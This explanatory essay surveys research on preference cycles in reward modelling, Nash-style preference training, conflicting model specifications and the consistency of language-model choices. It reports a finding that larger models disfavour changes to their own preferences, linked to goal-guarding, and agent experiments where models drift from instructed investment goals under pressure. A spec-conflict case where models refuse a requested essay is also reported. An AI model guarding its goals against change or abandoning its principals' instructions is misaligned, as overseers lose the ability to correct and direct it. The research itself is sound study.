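Bales points to institutions that have survived strong competition despite being inconsistent. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce preference cycles. Democracies compete with other states for wealth and power, even though one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z and the next Z to X. Presumably the inconsistency does them little harm, or voting has advantages that make up for it. For example, a board that wastes $10,000 a year by changing its mind can still outlast a rival whose perfectly consistent owner makes one $50,000 mistake.

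Natural selection doesn't reliably favour consistent choices either. When the fittest strategy violates transitivity, as in the model by Houston, McNamara and Steer, selection would remove the animals whose choices looked more consistent.

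## What does training on contradictory objectives produce?

Companies train language models on the judgements of many people. Majority votes can produce a preference cycle even when every voter's preferences are consistent, so this training data can contain a cycle that no individual holds. Many companies also train their models on written principles, which can conflict. The effect of these contradictions on a model's behaviour depends largely on how developers train it.

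### One score for each answer

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to people's choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that someone picks A is

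P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted chance depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 88% with a lead of two points.

Suppose three equal groups of labellers rank three answers the way the three flatmates ranked their flats. Two thirds of the labellers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, for the same reason that no utility function fits a preference cycle.

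The scores that fit best depend on which pairs people compare. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score. If nobody compares A with C, the best fit puts A 0.69 points ahead of B and B 0.69 ahead of C. Those scores imply that 80% of people would pick A over C, when only a third would.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They require only that the reward model score the majority's preferred answer higher, whatever the size of the majority. If no vote is tied, such a reward model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

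They also calculate how likely a cycle is. They assume that each labeller draws a strict ranking of all the answers at random, independently of the other labellers. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, each answer has a weight, and the labeller fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining answers with probabilities proportional to their weights. With at least three labellers and weights within fixed limits, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

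This doesn't show that the public as a whole has cyclic preferences. In the version with weights, the chance that a labeller ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. If the weights differ, a large enough crowd would almost certainly vote in the order of the weights, without a cycle. The cycles in this version come from asking a few people about many answers. Real populations can still have cyclic preferences, as in the example with three equal groups. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three answers produced a cycle.

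### A learner that goes in circles

A reward model with fixed scores gives the language model a fixed target, even if the scores are wrong, whereas a learner that competes against itself has a target that changes as it learns. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors against copies of itself, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it plays 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, rock wins 20% of the time and loses 30%, for an average score of −0.1. Paper averages 0.3 and scissors −0.2.

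Under a rule known as replicator dynamics, each option's share grows continuously at a rate equal to how much better it does than the average, which is zero in this game:

- Rock grows at the rate (scissors − paper).
- Paper grows at the rate (rock − scissors).
- Scissors grows at the rate (paper − rock).

These three rates always add up to zero. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so the product of the three shares never changes. Here it stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. With equal shares the product would be 0.037, so the learner can never reach them. It moves from mostly rock to 50% paper, then to 50% scissors, and back to its starting point. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that this game always produces such loops. They also prove that in larger games of the same kind, the shares return close to almost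 any starting point infinitely often, provided the game has an equilibrium that uses every option.

The orbit closes only if wins and losses balance. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) includes a theorem that the learner settles down if wins outweigh losses in a certain sense. But when people compare two answers, one answer's gain is always the other's loss, so wins and losses always balance in a preference cycle.

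Computers learn in separate steps, which makes things worse. Suppose that at each step the learner multiplies each share by 1 plus that option's average result. Rock goes from 50% to 50% × 0.9 = 45%, paper from 30% to 39%, and scissors from 20% to 16%. Here is how it continues:

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.030 |
| 1 | 45.0% | 39.0% | 16.0% | 0.028 |
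| 2 | 34.7% | 50.3% | 15.0% | 0.026 |
| 4 | 12.8% | 63.2% | 24.0% | 0.019 |
| 8 | 10.6% | 7.5% | 81.9% | 0.007 |
| 12 | 78.4% | 0.6% | 21.0% | 0.001 |

After twelve steps the learner is back to playing mostly rock, but it is much further from equal shares than when it started. The first step multiplied the product of the three shares by 0.9 × 1.3 × 0.8 = 0.936. Three positive numbers that average 1 always have a product below 1 unless they are all equal, so every step moves the learner further from equal shares. With steps a tenth of the size, the product would still fall, but by only 0.07% on the first step instead of 6.4%.

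Some methods for training language models use a similar update. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that repeatedly raises the probability of answers that do well against the model's own current answers. If the labellers' preferences contained a cycle, the model's most probable answer could keep changing even though those preferences stayed the same. Someone comparing two versions of the model might conclude that its developers had changed what they wanted.

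### Training towards a Nash equilibrium

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the single score with a trained preference model, which takes two answers and estimates how often people would choose the first. They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, here meaning a way of answering that no alternative would beat more than half the time.

In the example with three equal groups of labellers, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. If a rival always answers A, this mixture ties when it also answers A, wins a third of the votes when it answers B, and wins two thirds when it answers C, so it averages half the votes. At this equilibrium, the cyclic preferences produce random variation between answers, with no trend over time.

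A cycle doesn't always lead to a mixture of answers. Liu and colleagues describe a case with four answers. Three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the only equilibrium is to give the fourth answer every time. They prove that when there are no ties, the model should always give the same answer if and only if one answer beats all the others.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which the equilibrium is also more stable than a reward score. Suppose there are 3,000 people in three equal groups. The first group always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B, and each group is evenly split on the other pairs. If ten people leave the first group and five of them join each of the others, A gets a slightly higher score than B or C. A model that fully maximises the score, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, will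 then always answer A. If the ten people had moved the other way, it would always answer B. The equilibrium barely changes, and in the first case it gives A and B 33.5% of the time each and C 33%.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than defining it. A learner that follows the continuous orbit in rock-paper-scissors plays each option a third of the time on average over a full loop, although its shares are never equal. Game theorists call this convergence on average. To benefit from it, a developer would have to keep every past version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) says this would take too much storage and computing time for language models. Developers therefore need the last version to be close to the equilibrium, a property called last-iterate convergence.

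Munos and colleagues achieve this by having the model compete against a blend of itself and the original model. A simple version of this idea stops the spiral in rock-paper-scissors. If we move every share a fifth of the way back to one third after each step, the learner has 39% rock, 32% paper and 29% scissors after twelve steps and keeps getting closer to equal shares. It reaches the exact equilibrium only because we pulled it towards equal shares, which are the equilibrium in this game. With a different original model, the method would settle on a compromise between that model and the equilibrium.

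Munos and colleagues tried their method on a model that summarises texts, and used another language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best version's summaries to a reward-trained model's 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a model that competed only against itself. They warn that the comparison with reward training isn't a fair test, because the two methods learned from different kinds of model.

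Later methods try to reach the equilibrium while relying less on the original model. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that an "optimistic" update, which anticipates the next round's results, reaches the original equilibrium without a pull toward the original model. Their proof requires an equilibrium that uses every possible answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible stability limit in plain self-play and adds a stabilising step, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) focuses on exploring a wider range of answers. However, the overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still says that these methods need careful, conservative updates for the last version to converge.

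### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues keep the score but add a second component for whatever the score can't explain. They work with log odds, the logarithm of the chance that an answer wins divided by the chance that it loses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log odds are simply the difference between two scores. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and C narrowly beats A. We can give A, B and C scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 and assign the rest to a cycle:

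| Comparison | First answer wins | Log odds | Difference in scores | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 67% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B against C | 67% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C against A | 52% | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

The scores alone would predict that A beats C. With the cyclic part added, the model gets all three comparisons right.

An earlier method could represent cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that, at any fixed size, it can't always represent both a complicated cycle and an answer that beats every answer in the cycle. Adding a separate score solves this, because a large enough score outweighs the cyclic part.

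Huang and colleagues' method produced modest gains on a benchmark where the model has to pick out the best answers. It averaged 57.63% with a small language model, against 56.40% for the best alternative, and 70.95% with a larger one, against 70.10%. Changes to the design had effects of similar size, and removing some components slightly improved the average. The researchers also acknowledge that the part meant for cycles may have captured some of the ordinary ranking. So the benchmark gains aren't strong evidence that cycles in people's preferences were limiting the older models' performance.

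They also use the split during training. The method at first doubles the weight of the scores and ignores the cycle, then gradually moves both towards their normal weights. With preferences from the small model, this raised the win rate on a test of written answers from 43% to 44.75%. But their proof of convergence covers only the average of all past versions, so it doesn't rule out cycling in the last one.

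### Has anyone seen a language model cycle during training?

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, come closest to an answer. They study training in rounds, where people compare answers from the current model and developers use the results to train the next one. Three settings determine whether the process is stable:

- β is how strongly each round responds to the comparisons.
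- λ is the share of the compared answers that comes from the current model instead of a fixed source.
- α, between 0 and 1, is how far the penalty for moving away is measured from the current model instead of the original one.

For three answers in a cycle, where each beats the next with a probability of 1/2 + a, they prove that training oscillates if it starts near the equilibrium but not exactly on it, and

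α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

With majorities of two thirds, *a* is 1/6. If the penalty always refers to the original model, α is 0, and training fails to settle only when β times λ exceeds 10.4. If α is 0.9, the threshold falls to 4.5. If α is 1, the penalty keeps each model close to the previous one, and any positive value of β times λ prevents training from settling.

Chen and colleagues then simulated 3,000 rounds with preferences based on human ratings of real answers, with four answers per prompt. They used 118 sets of preferences with a cycle and 4,924 that satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles. In the sets with cycles, oscillation generally grew as they raised the settings, though it varied a lot between sets.

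These cycles were partly artificial, because Chen and colleagues chose at random which quality to compare for each pair of answers. The simulated model was also only a list of four probabilities. In a real language model, training on one prompt affects the answers to others, which could weaken a cycle or spread it.

The experiments with real language models weren't designed to detect cycling. Munos and colleagues compared finished models, and Huang and colleagues made their main comparison after three rounds of training, while the rock-paper-scissors learner needed about twelve steps to complete a cycle. Munos and colleagues' results do contain a tiny preference loop. The judge preferred an averaged model to the reward-trained one 51.0% of the time, the reward-trained one to the self-play model 51.1% of the time, and the self-play model to the averaged one 51.2% of the time. Margins that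 small could easily be noise, and a loop among finished models doesn't show that any of them cycled during training.

There is proof that cycling can happen, and it appears in simulations, but none of these experiments shows it in a real language model. Training in rounds may more often narrow a model's answers than make them cycle. In the simulations without cycles, stronger settings made the model give the top answer nearly every time. An observer would see the answers move steadily in one direction, even though the underlying preferences were consistent.

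### When written principles conflict

Some contradictions are in the instructions themselves. A model specification, which sets out how a company wants its models to behave, can contain principles that conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that such conflicts leave a lot to the discretion of the people and training algorithms that rank a model's answers. If they settle similar cases differently, the model learns from inconsistent examples.

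In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts using 150,000 random pairs drawn from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats.

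Zhang and colleagues generated more than 410,000 requests and narrowed them down to about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

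Three language models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification, to test whether the specification itself was at fault. All five models failed together on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly. If the rules were clear, such varied answers should usually include at least one that complies.

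Some of these cases were direct contradictions. Under OpenAI's document, models had to assume that users have good intentions, but also avoid giving help that could cause harm. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone dangerous, models broke one of these principles whether they answered or refused. In other cases the principles allowed very different responses. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered no alternative, but the judges passed all five responses.

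The judges often disagreed too, mostly because they interpreted the principles differently. Each pair reached the same verdict only about 70% of the time, so the exact failure rates depend on who is judging. The rates are also weak evidence of how models behave in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult.

The main effect of the conflicts was to let different models settle on different priorities. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Each model can be consistent in its own choices and still choose differently from the others.

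Principles can also conflict without causing disagreement between models. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals followed the principle of factual accuracy but broke the rule that no topic is off limits. The models apparently all resolved the conflict the same way, so their behaviour looked consistent.

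## How consistent are the preferences of language models?

A language model can answer thousands of questions in separate conversations, so researchers can test its choices much more thoroughly than Tversky could test his eight students. One team found almost no preference cycles in the largest models, while others found that every model they tested broke some rule of consistency. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the teams counted as inconsistent. In all these studies, "preferences" means patterns in a model's answers, whatever causes them.

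### Cycles among 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring a reply of "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The team presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then estimated how likely a model's choices among three randomly drawn outcomes were to form a cycle. The probability was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices.

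The team also fitted a utility function to each model's choices and used it to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

A model can rank outcomes without a cycle and still have preferences that conflict across time. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. A hyperbola fitted its choices much better than an exponential curve did, and Ainslie reports the same for people and animals. But one reward was always immediate, so the experiment couldn't test whether GPT-4o would first choose to wait and later reverse that choice.

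### When a model always picks the first option

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car either way. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking "A" when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and they found that this made utility functions fit most models' choices much better, which supports their conclusion.

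In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) count the same behaviour as inconsistent. They had 20 models choose between tasks and carry out the ones they chose. The options were questions, mostly from Quora, in one experiment and work tasks from 44 occupations in another. The two options in each pair appeared in random order, so a model that always picked the first would in effect choose at random, and a quarter of its sets of three options would be cycles.

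On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But several of the weaker models also had strong position biases. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B was biased enough to pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that would pick one position at least 76% of the time between equal options. The correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60 across 14 models, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. So the trend on the Quora questions is probably real, but the evidence from the work tasks is weak.

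Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they think a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever causes the cycles. But whether the model would lose money depends on who arranges the options. Suppose GPT-4o would also pick whichever option came first if the sum were $2,500 or $4,000. A trader could buy the model's car for $2,500 by listing the money first, then sell it back for $4,000 by listing the car first, making $1,500 a round. The model would then be like Grace's agent with two prices for an apple, even though its choices look like harmless indifference when averaged over both orders.

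### Making an option better

Someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok should still prefer Cardiff if the hotel there improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested language models for this kind of consistency. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They checked the resulting seven-step ladders and kept 100.

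They compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model chooses step 4 over a statement half the time, it should choose step 5 over the same statement at least half the time. A model passes on a given ladder and statement only if its rate never falls from one step to the next. On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time. This table shows the pass rates of the six models tested both with and without reasoning, meaning that the model works through the question in writing before it answers:

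| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, especially GPT-5.4 Nano. Larger models didn't always do better: GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full-sized GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make them more coherent, but they didn't test this.

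When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better (higher) step 97.3% of the time on average. So a model could prefer step 5 to step 4 and still choose step 5 over a third option less often than it chose step 4 over that option.

A single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, so a model can have a pass rate of 60% even if dips are uncommon at each step. If each of the six moves up the ladder had an independent 8% chance of producing a dip, a model would pass about 61% of the time (0.92⁶).

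A model can also pass without responding to the improvements. If it always chooses the fixed statement, the rate at which it chooses the improving option is zero at every step, so it never falls. That choice may be reasonable when the fixed statement describes something far more important, but it is little evidence of consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of cases with a clear upward trend (58%). Reasoning also reduced that share for all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of their improvement may come from responding less to the changes. Claude may also have had an advantage because it wrote the ladders.

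Ajayi and colleagues found more failures on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. However, they used only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species.

### Why few cycles can go with many reversals

Most failures on the ladders needn't involve a preference cycle. Suppose a model makes these choices:

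- It chooses step 5 over step 4 98% of the time.
- It chooses step 4 over a fixed statement 90% of the time.
- It chooses step 5 over the same statement 80% of the time.

The model fails the ladder test because its rate drops from 90% to 80%. It also violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires it to prefer step 5 to the statement at least 98% of the time. But it still prefers step 5 80% of the time, so there is no cycle. A cycle would require that rate to fall below 50%.

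The options also differ. Mazeika and colleagues drew theirs at random from a varied list, so many comparisons were as easy as choosing between a kayak and an asteroid strike. But neighbouring steps on a ladder are similar, so a small change in how the model reads a sentence can outweigh the difference between them. Tversky's results also depended on how far apart the options were.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports both patterns in a single experiment. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Cycles were rare, and four models had none among the sets of three that could be scored. Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst, with transitive choices in 85.7% of its sets.

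But adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds between the original portfolios changed by a factor of three. For example, a model that chose one portfolio nine times as often as the other might now choose it only three times as often. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. The model in the example still prefers the same portfolio, so this kind of inconsistency changes which portfolio a model prefers only when it ranks the two nearly equally.

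### One noisy ranking or several consistent ones?

Choices from a single noisy ranking should usually satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, apart from sampling error. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They also judged dilemmas from an online experiment called the Moral Machine, in which a runaway car must kill one of two people. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

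The test has four steps:

1. Score each item by how often it wins against all the others.
2. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning. The curve can have any shape, as long as a larger gap never means a smaller chance.
3. Simulate many sets of choices from this curve, to see how often sampling error alone produces violations of strong stochastic transitivity, and how large they are.
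4. Compare the simulated violations with the real ones.

The real violations were significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. They remained significant when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so position bias doesn't explain them. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

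This doesn't rule out every kind of noise. The utility function that Mazeika and colleagues use lets some outcomes vary in value more than others. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average values of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The model will then choose B over C almost always, but A over C only 63% of the time. That violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the model has a single ranking. But such a utility function can't produce a majority cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices.

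Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. They point out that language models learn from millions of writers and many human raters with conflicting values. Suppose a model judges three jokes by one of three standards, and picks the standard at random each time it answers:

| Standard | Share of answers | Funniest | Middle | Least funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
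| Wordplay | 40% | A | B | C |
| Surprise | 35% | B | C | A |
| Silliness | 25% | C | A | B |

The model chooses A over B 65% of the time because A beats B on wordplay and silliness. It chooses B over C 75% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, although none of the three rankings contains one. Chawla and colleagues also allow for guessing. If a fifth of the answers were 50/50 guesses, the rates would be 62%, 70% and 58%, and the cycle would remain.

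To fit real data, they allow up to five rankings, give each its own set of Bradley-Terry scores, and estimate how often the model uses it. They then calculate an effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to those the model seldom uses. In the joke example it would be 2.9, because the shares are slightly unequal. On the moral dilemmas it ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers. A ranking that favored children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the human choices, and one that favored doctors and executives accounted for 26%. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the one that favored children.

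In most cases, several rankings predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as one. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. This supports the proposal, but it has some weak points:

- In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method settled on one ranking, although the earlier test had rejected a single noisy ranking almost everywhere. Something else must explain at least some of the violations.
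- Different rankings needn't reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact.
- On artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, so the highest counts are unreliable.

How long a model keeps the same ranking also matters. Suppose an agent chooses between three goods as the model chooses between the jokes. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, each for a tiny fee. If the agent picks a new ranking for each offer, it will accept all three 29% of the time (0.60 × 0.75 × 0.65). If it keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it will never accept all three, because no single ranking can put C above A, B above C and A above B. Both kinds of agent would give the same percentages if every question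 came in a new conversation, so we can't use such percentages to tell them apart.

### Payments that don't add up

A ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described to six models what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and asked for answers in amounts of money. In some questions, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. In others, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another. The models were therefore judging someone else's preferences, as an assistant would when shopping for a user.

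Suppose a model's answers imply that a traveller would pay $400 for room X and $300 for room Y, and both rooms cost $250. The price of X would then have to rise by $100 to make the two offers equally good. If the model's direct answer for this increase is $60, no pair of values fits all three answers. The closest pair is about $387 and $313, which misses each answer by about $13.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so random variation would largely cancel out. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical miss was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The team divided the questions into nine groups and tested each separately. Five models failed in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. But Qwen had the largest misses on hotels, so failing in fewer groups doesn't make it the most consistent. Its answers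 probably varied more, which would make a real mismatch harder to tell from chance.

The size of a preference was again less stable than its direction. Answers to the two kinds of question gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%. These reversals resemble the preference reversals that psychologists found with bets. The test also assumes that a dollar matters equally however much the person has already spent, so a model that answered as if the budget were tight could fail for a sensible reason.

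The studies therefore set quite different standards:

| Study | What the models did | Models | What counted as inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Chose between 500 outcomes | 23 | A cycle among three outcomes |
| Wang and colleagues | Chose a task and started on it | 20 | A cycle, including one caused by position bias |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Compared weaker and stronger versions of an outcome with fixed statements | 16 configurations | Any drop in an outcome's success as it improved |
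| Chawla and colleagues | Compared jokes, cities, isotopes and people in danger | 7 | Larger violations of strong stochastic transitivity than one noisy ranking would produce |
| Ford and colleagues | Stated payments on someone's behalf | 6 | Amounts that no set of dollar values fits |
| Buchanan and Foster | Chose between portfolios | 12 | Violations of any of six rules, including a change in odds when a worse option appears |

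A model that always ranks its options in the same order has no preference cycles. It can still fail the stricter tests if the strength of its preferences depends on the wording, the other options or the type of question.

### Has anyone money-pumped a language model?

Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a money pump to take money from a person whose model makes cyclic choices, but they report no attempt to do this. The closest studies test beliefs rather than preferences. They look for Dutch books, which Ramsey described as sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

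In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected models' forecasts of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against them. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had more complicated logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the incoherence ten times worse. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a similar search that includes checking whether a model gives the same event different probabilities under different descriptions.

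Someone can also use bets to exploit a forecaster over time. Suppose a model now puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50%, but the forecasts it might give on Friday, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, average 70%. Someone could offer it a series of contracts, each fair by its own forecast at the time, that together lose money for certain. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives the largest sure loss, when the forecaster can't lose more than it has, as *D*/(1 + *D*) of its starting wealth, where *D* is the difference between the two probabilities. Here *D* is 0.2, so the model could lose a sixth of its money.

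Andrews and Sarkar calculated what a bettor could win from the models' answers, but none of these studies reports a direct test of a money pump. Such a test would offer a model one swap after another, show it the fees it had paid, and record when it stopped. It would show whether the model judges each offer alone, looks ahead, or refuses to buy back what it gave up. The number of cycles in the model's survey answers wouldn't necessarily predict the result. A language model might stop even sooner than the people in Chu and Chu's experiment if it recognised the pattern from descriptions of money pumps in its training text.

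### Do preferences change during a conversation?

None of these studies follows an agent's preferences through a single deployment. Buchanan and Foster put every question in a separate session, and Ford and colleagues left earlier questions and answers out of each prompt. This keeps one answer from affecting the next, but the results can't show whether an inconsistency grows, persists or disappears while an agent works. Comparing small models with large ones can't show this either, because it measures differences between models rather than changes in one model over time.

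Mazeika and colleagues asked models about changes in their own preferences. Their list of outcomes included some in which the model would come to prefer something it currently ranked lower. Larger models tended to rate such an outcome lower when the reversal was bigger. This fits Omohundro's expectation that capable systems will try to guard their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

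They also tested whether a long text would shift a model's preferences. They put material from a software repair task before the preference questions and revealed more of it in ten stages. The average utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes barely moved, and for GPT-4o mini the trend lines' slopes were between −0.06 and 0.07. If those slopes are per stage, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 over the whole test, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. But the software material was unrelated to the outcomes, and the model was not pursuing a goal that conflicted with them. GPT-4o mini may respond quite differently to hours of work under competing instructions.

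## Do AI agents given conflicting goals drift from their instructions?

GPT-4o mini's preferences barely changed while it read about an unrelated software repair. The model was much less stable in the experiment that started the research on goal drift, where it was told to pursue one goal but received a stream of messages favouring another.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, manage investments for a fictional firm. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each of 30 quarters, the agent could buy stocks that suited one goal or the other. It also received news reports and messages from investors and staff in favour of the goal it had not been given, and praise if it moved towards that goal. None of these directly told it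 to change its goal.

The drift score is how far an agent's share of suitable stocks falls between an undisturbed run and a run under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and the highest possible score is 1. The team average the score over 20 pairs of runs, counting a pair as 0 if the agent does better under pressure. Small scores can therefore come from chance. An agent whose share was 10 points higher under pressure in half the pairs and 10 points lower in the other half would score 0.05, even though it had no tendency to drift.

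The actual scores were far too large for that. With simple instructions, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9.

Stronger instructions significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals, and almost eliminated it. The agent was told that it had only one goal, that it should spend its whole budget on that goal, and that it should ignore the other. Unlike these instructions, an order to maximise profit doesn't rule out giving emissions some weight, so an agent that did so after investors complained may have thought it was doing what the firm wanted.

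### Does the agent copy its own record?

Arike and colleagues also tested agents that had to pursue profit temporarily, for up to 64 quarters, and then return to cutting emissions. Even with the stronger instructions and no messages in favour of profit, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though in the hardest tests it didn't sell all the stocks it should have. Across models, agents drifted more by failing to sell the old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

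An agent could stay on course in the 30-quarter test by repeating its earlier purchases, but in this test repeating them was the mistake. Filler of the same length as the record mostly caused much less drift, so the record's length didn't explain it. To test whether agents were copying the pattern of their own behaviour, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with a meaningless sentence, repeated over and over, and left the incoming messages in place. Drift scores rose with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be affected most.

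Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the team call the evidence "only suggestive". The scoring is also a problem, because an agent that copies nonsense can't place any orders and gets the maximum score for that. The result shows that a long record can stop an agent from doing its job, which is different from turning it towards a rival goal.

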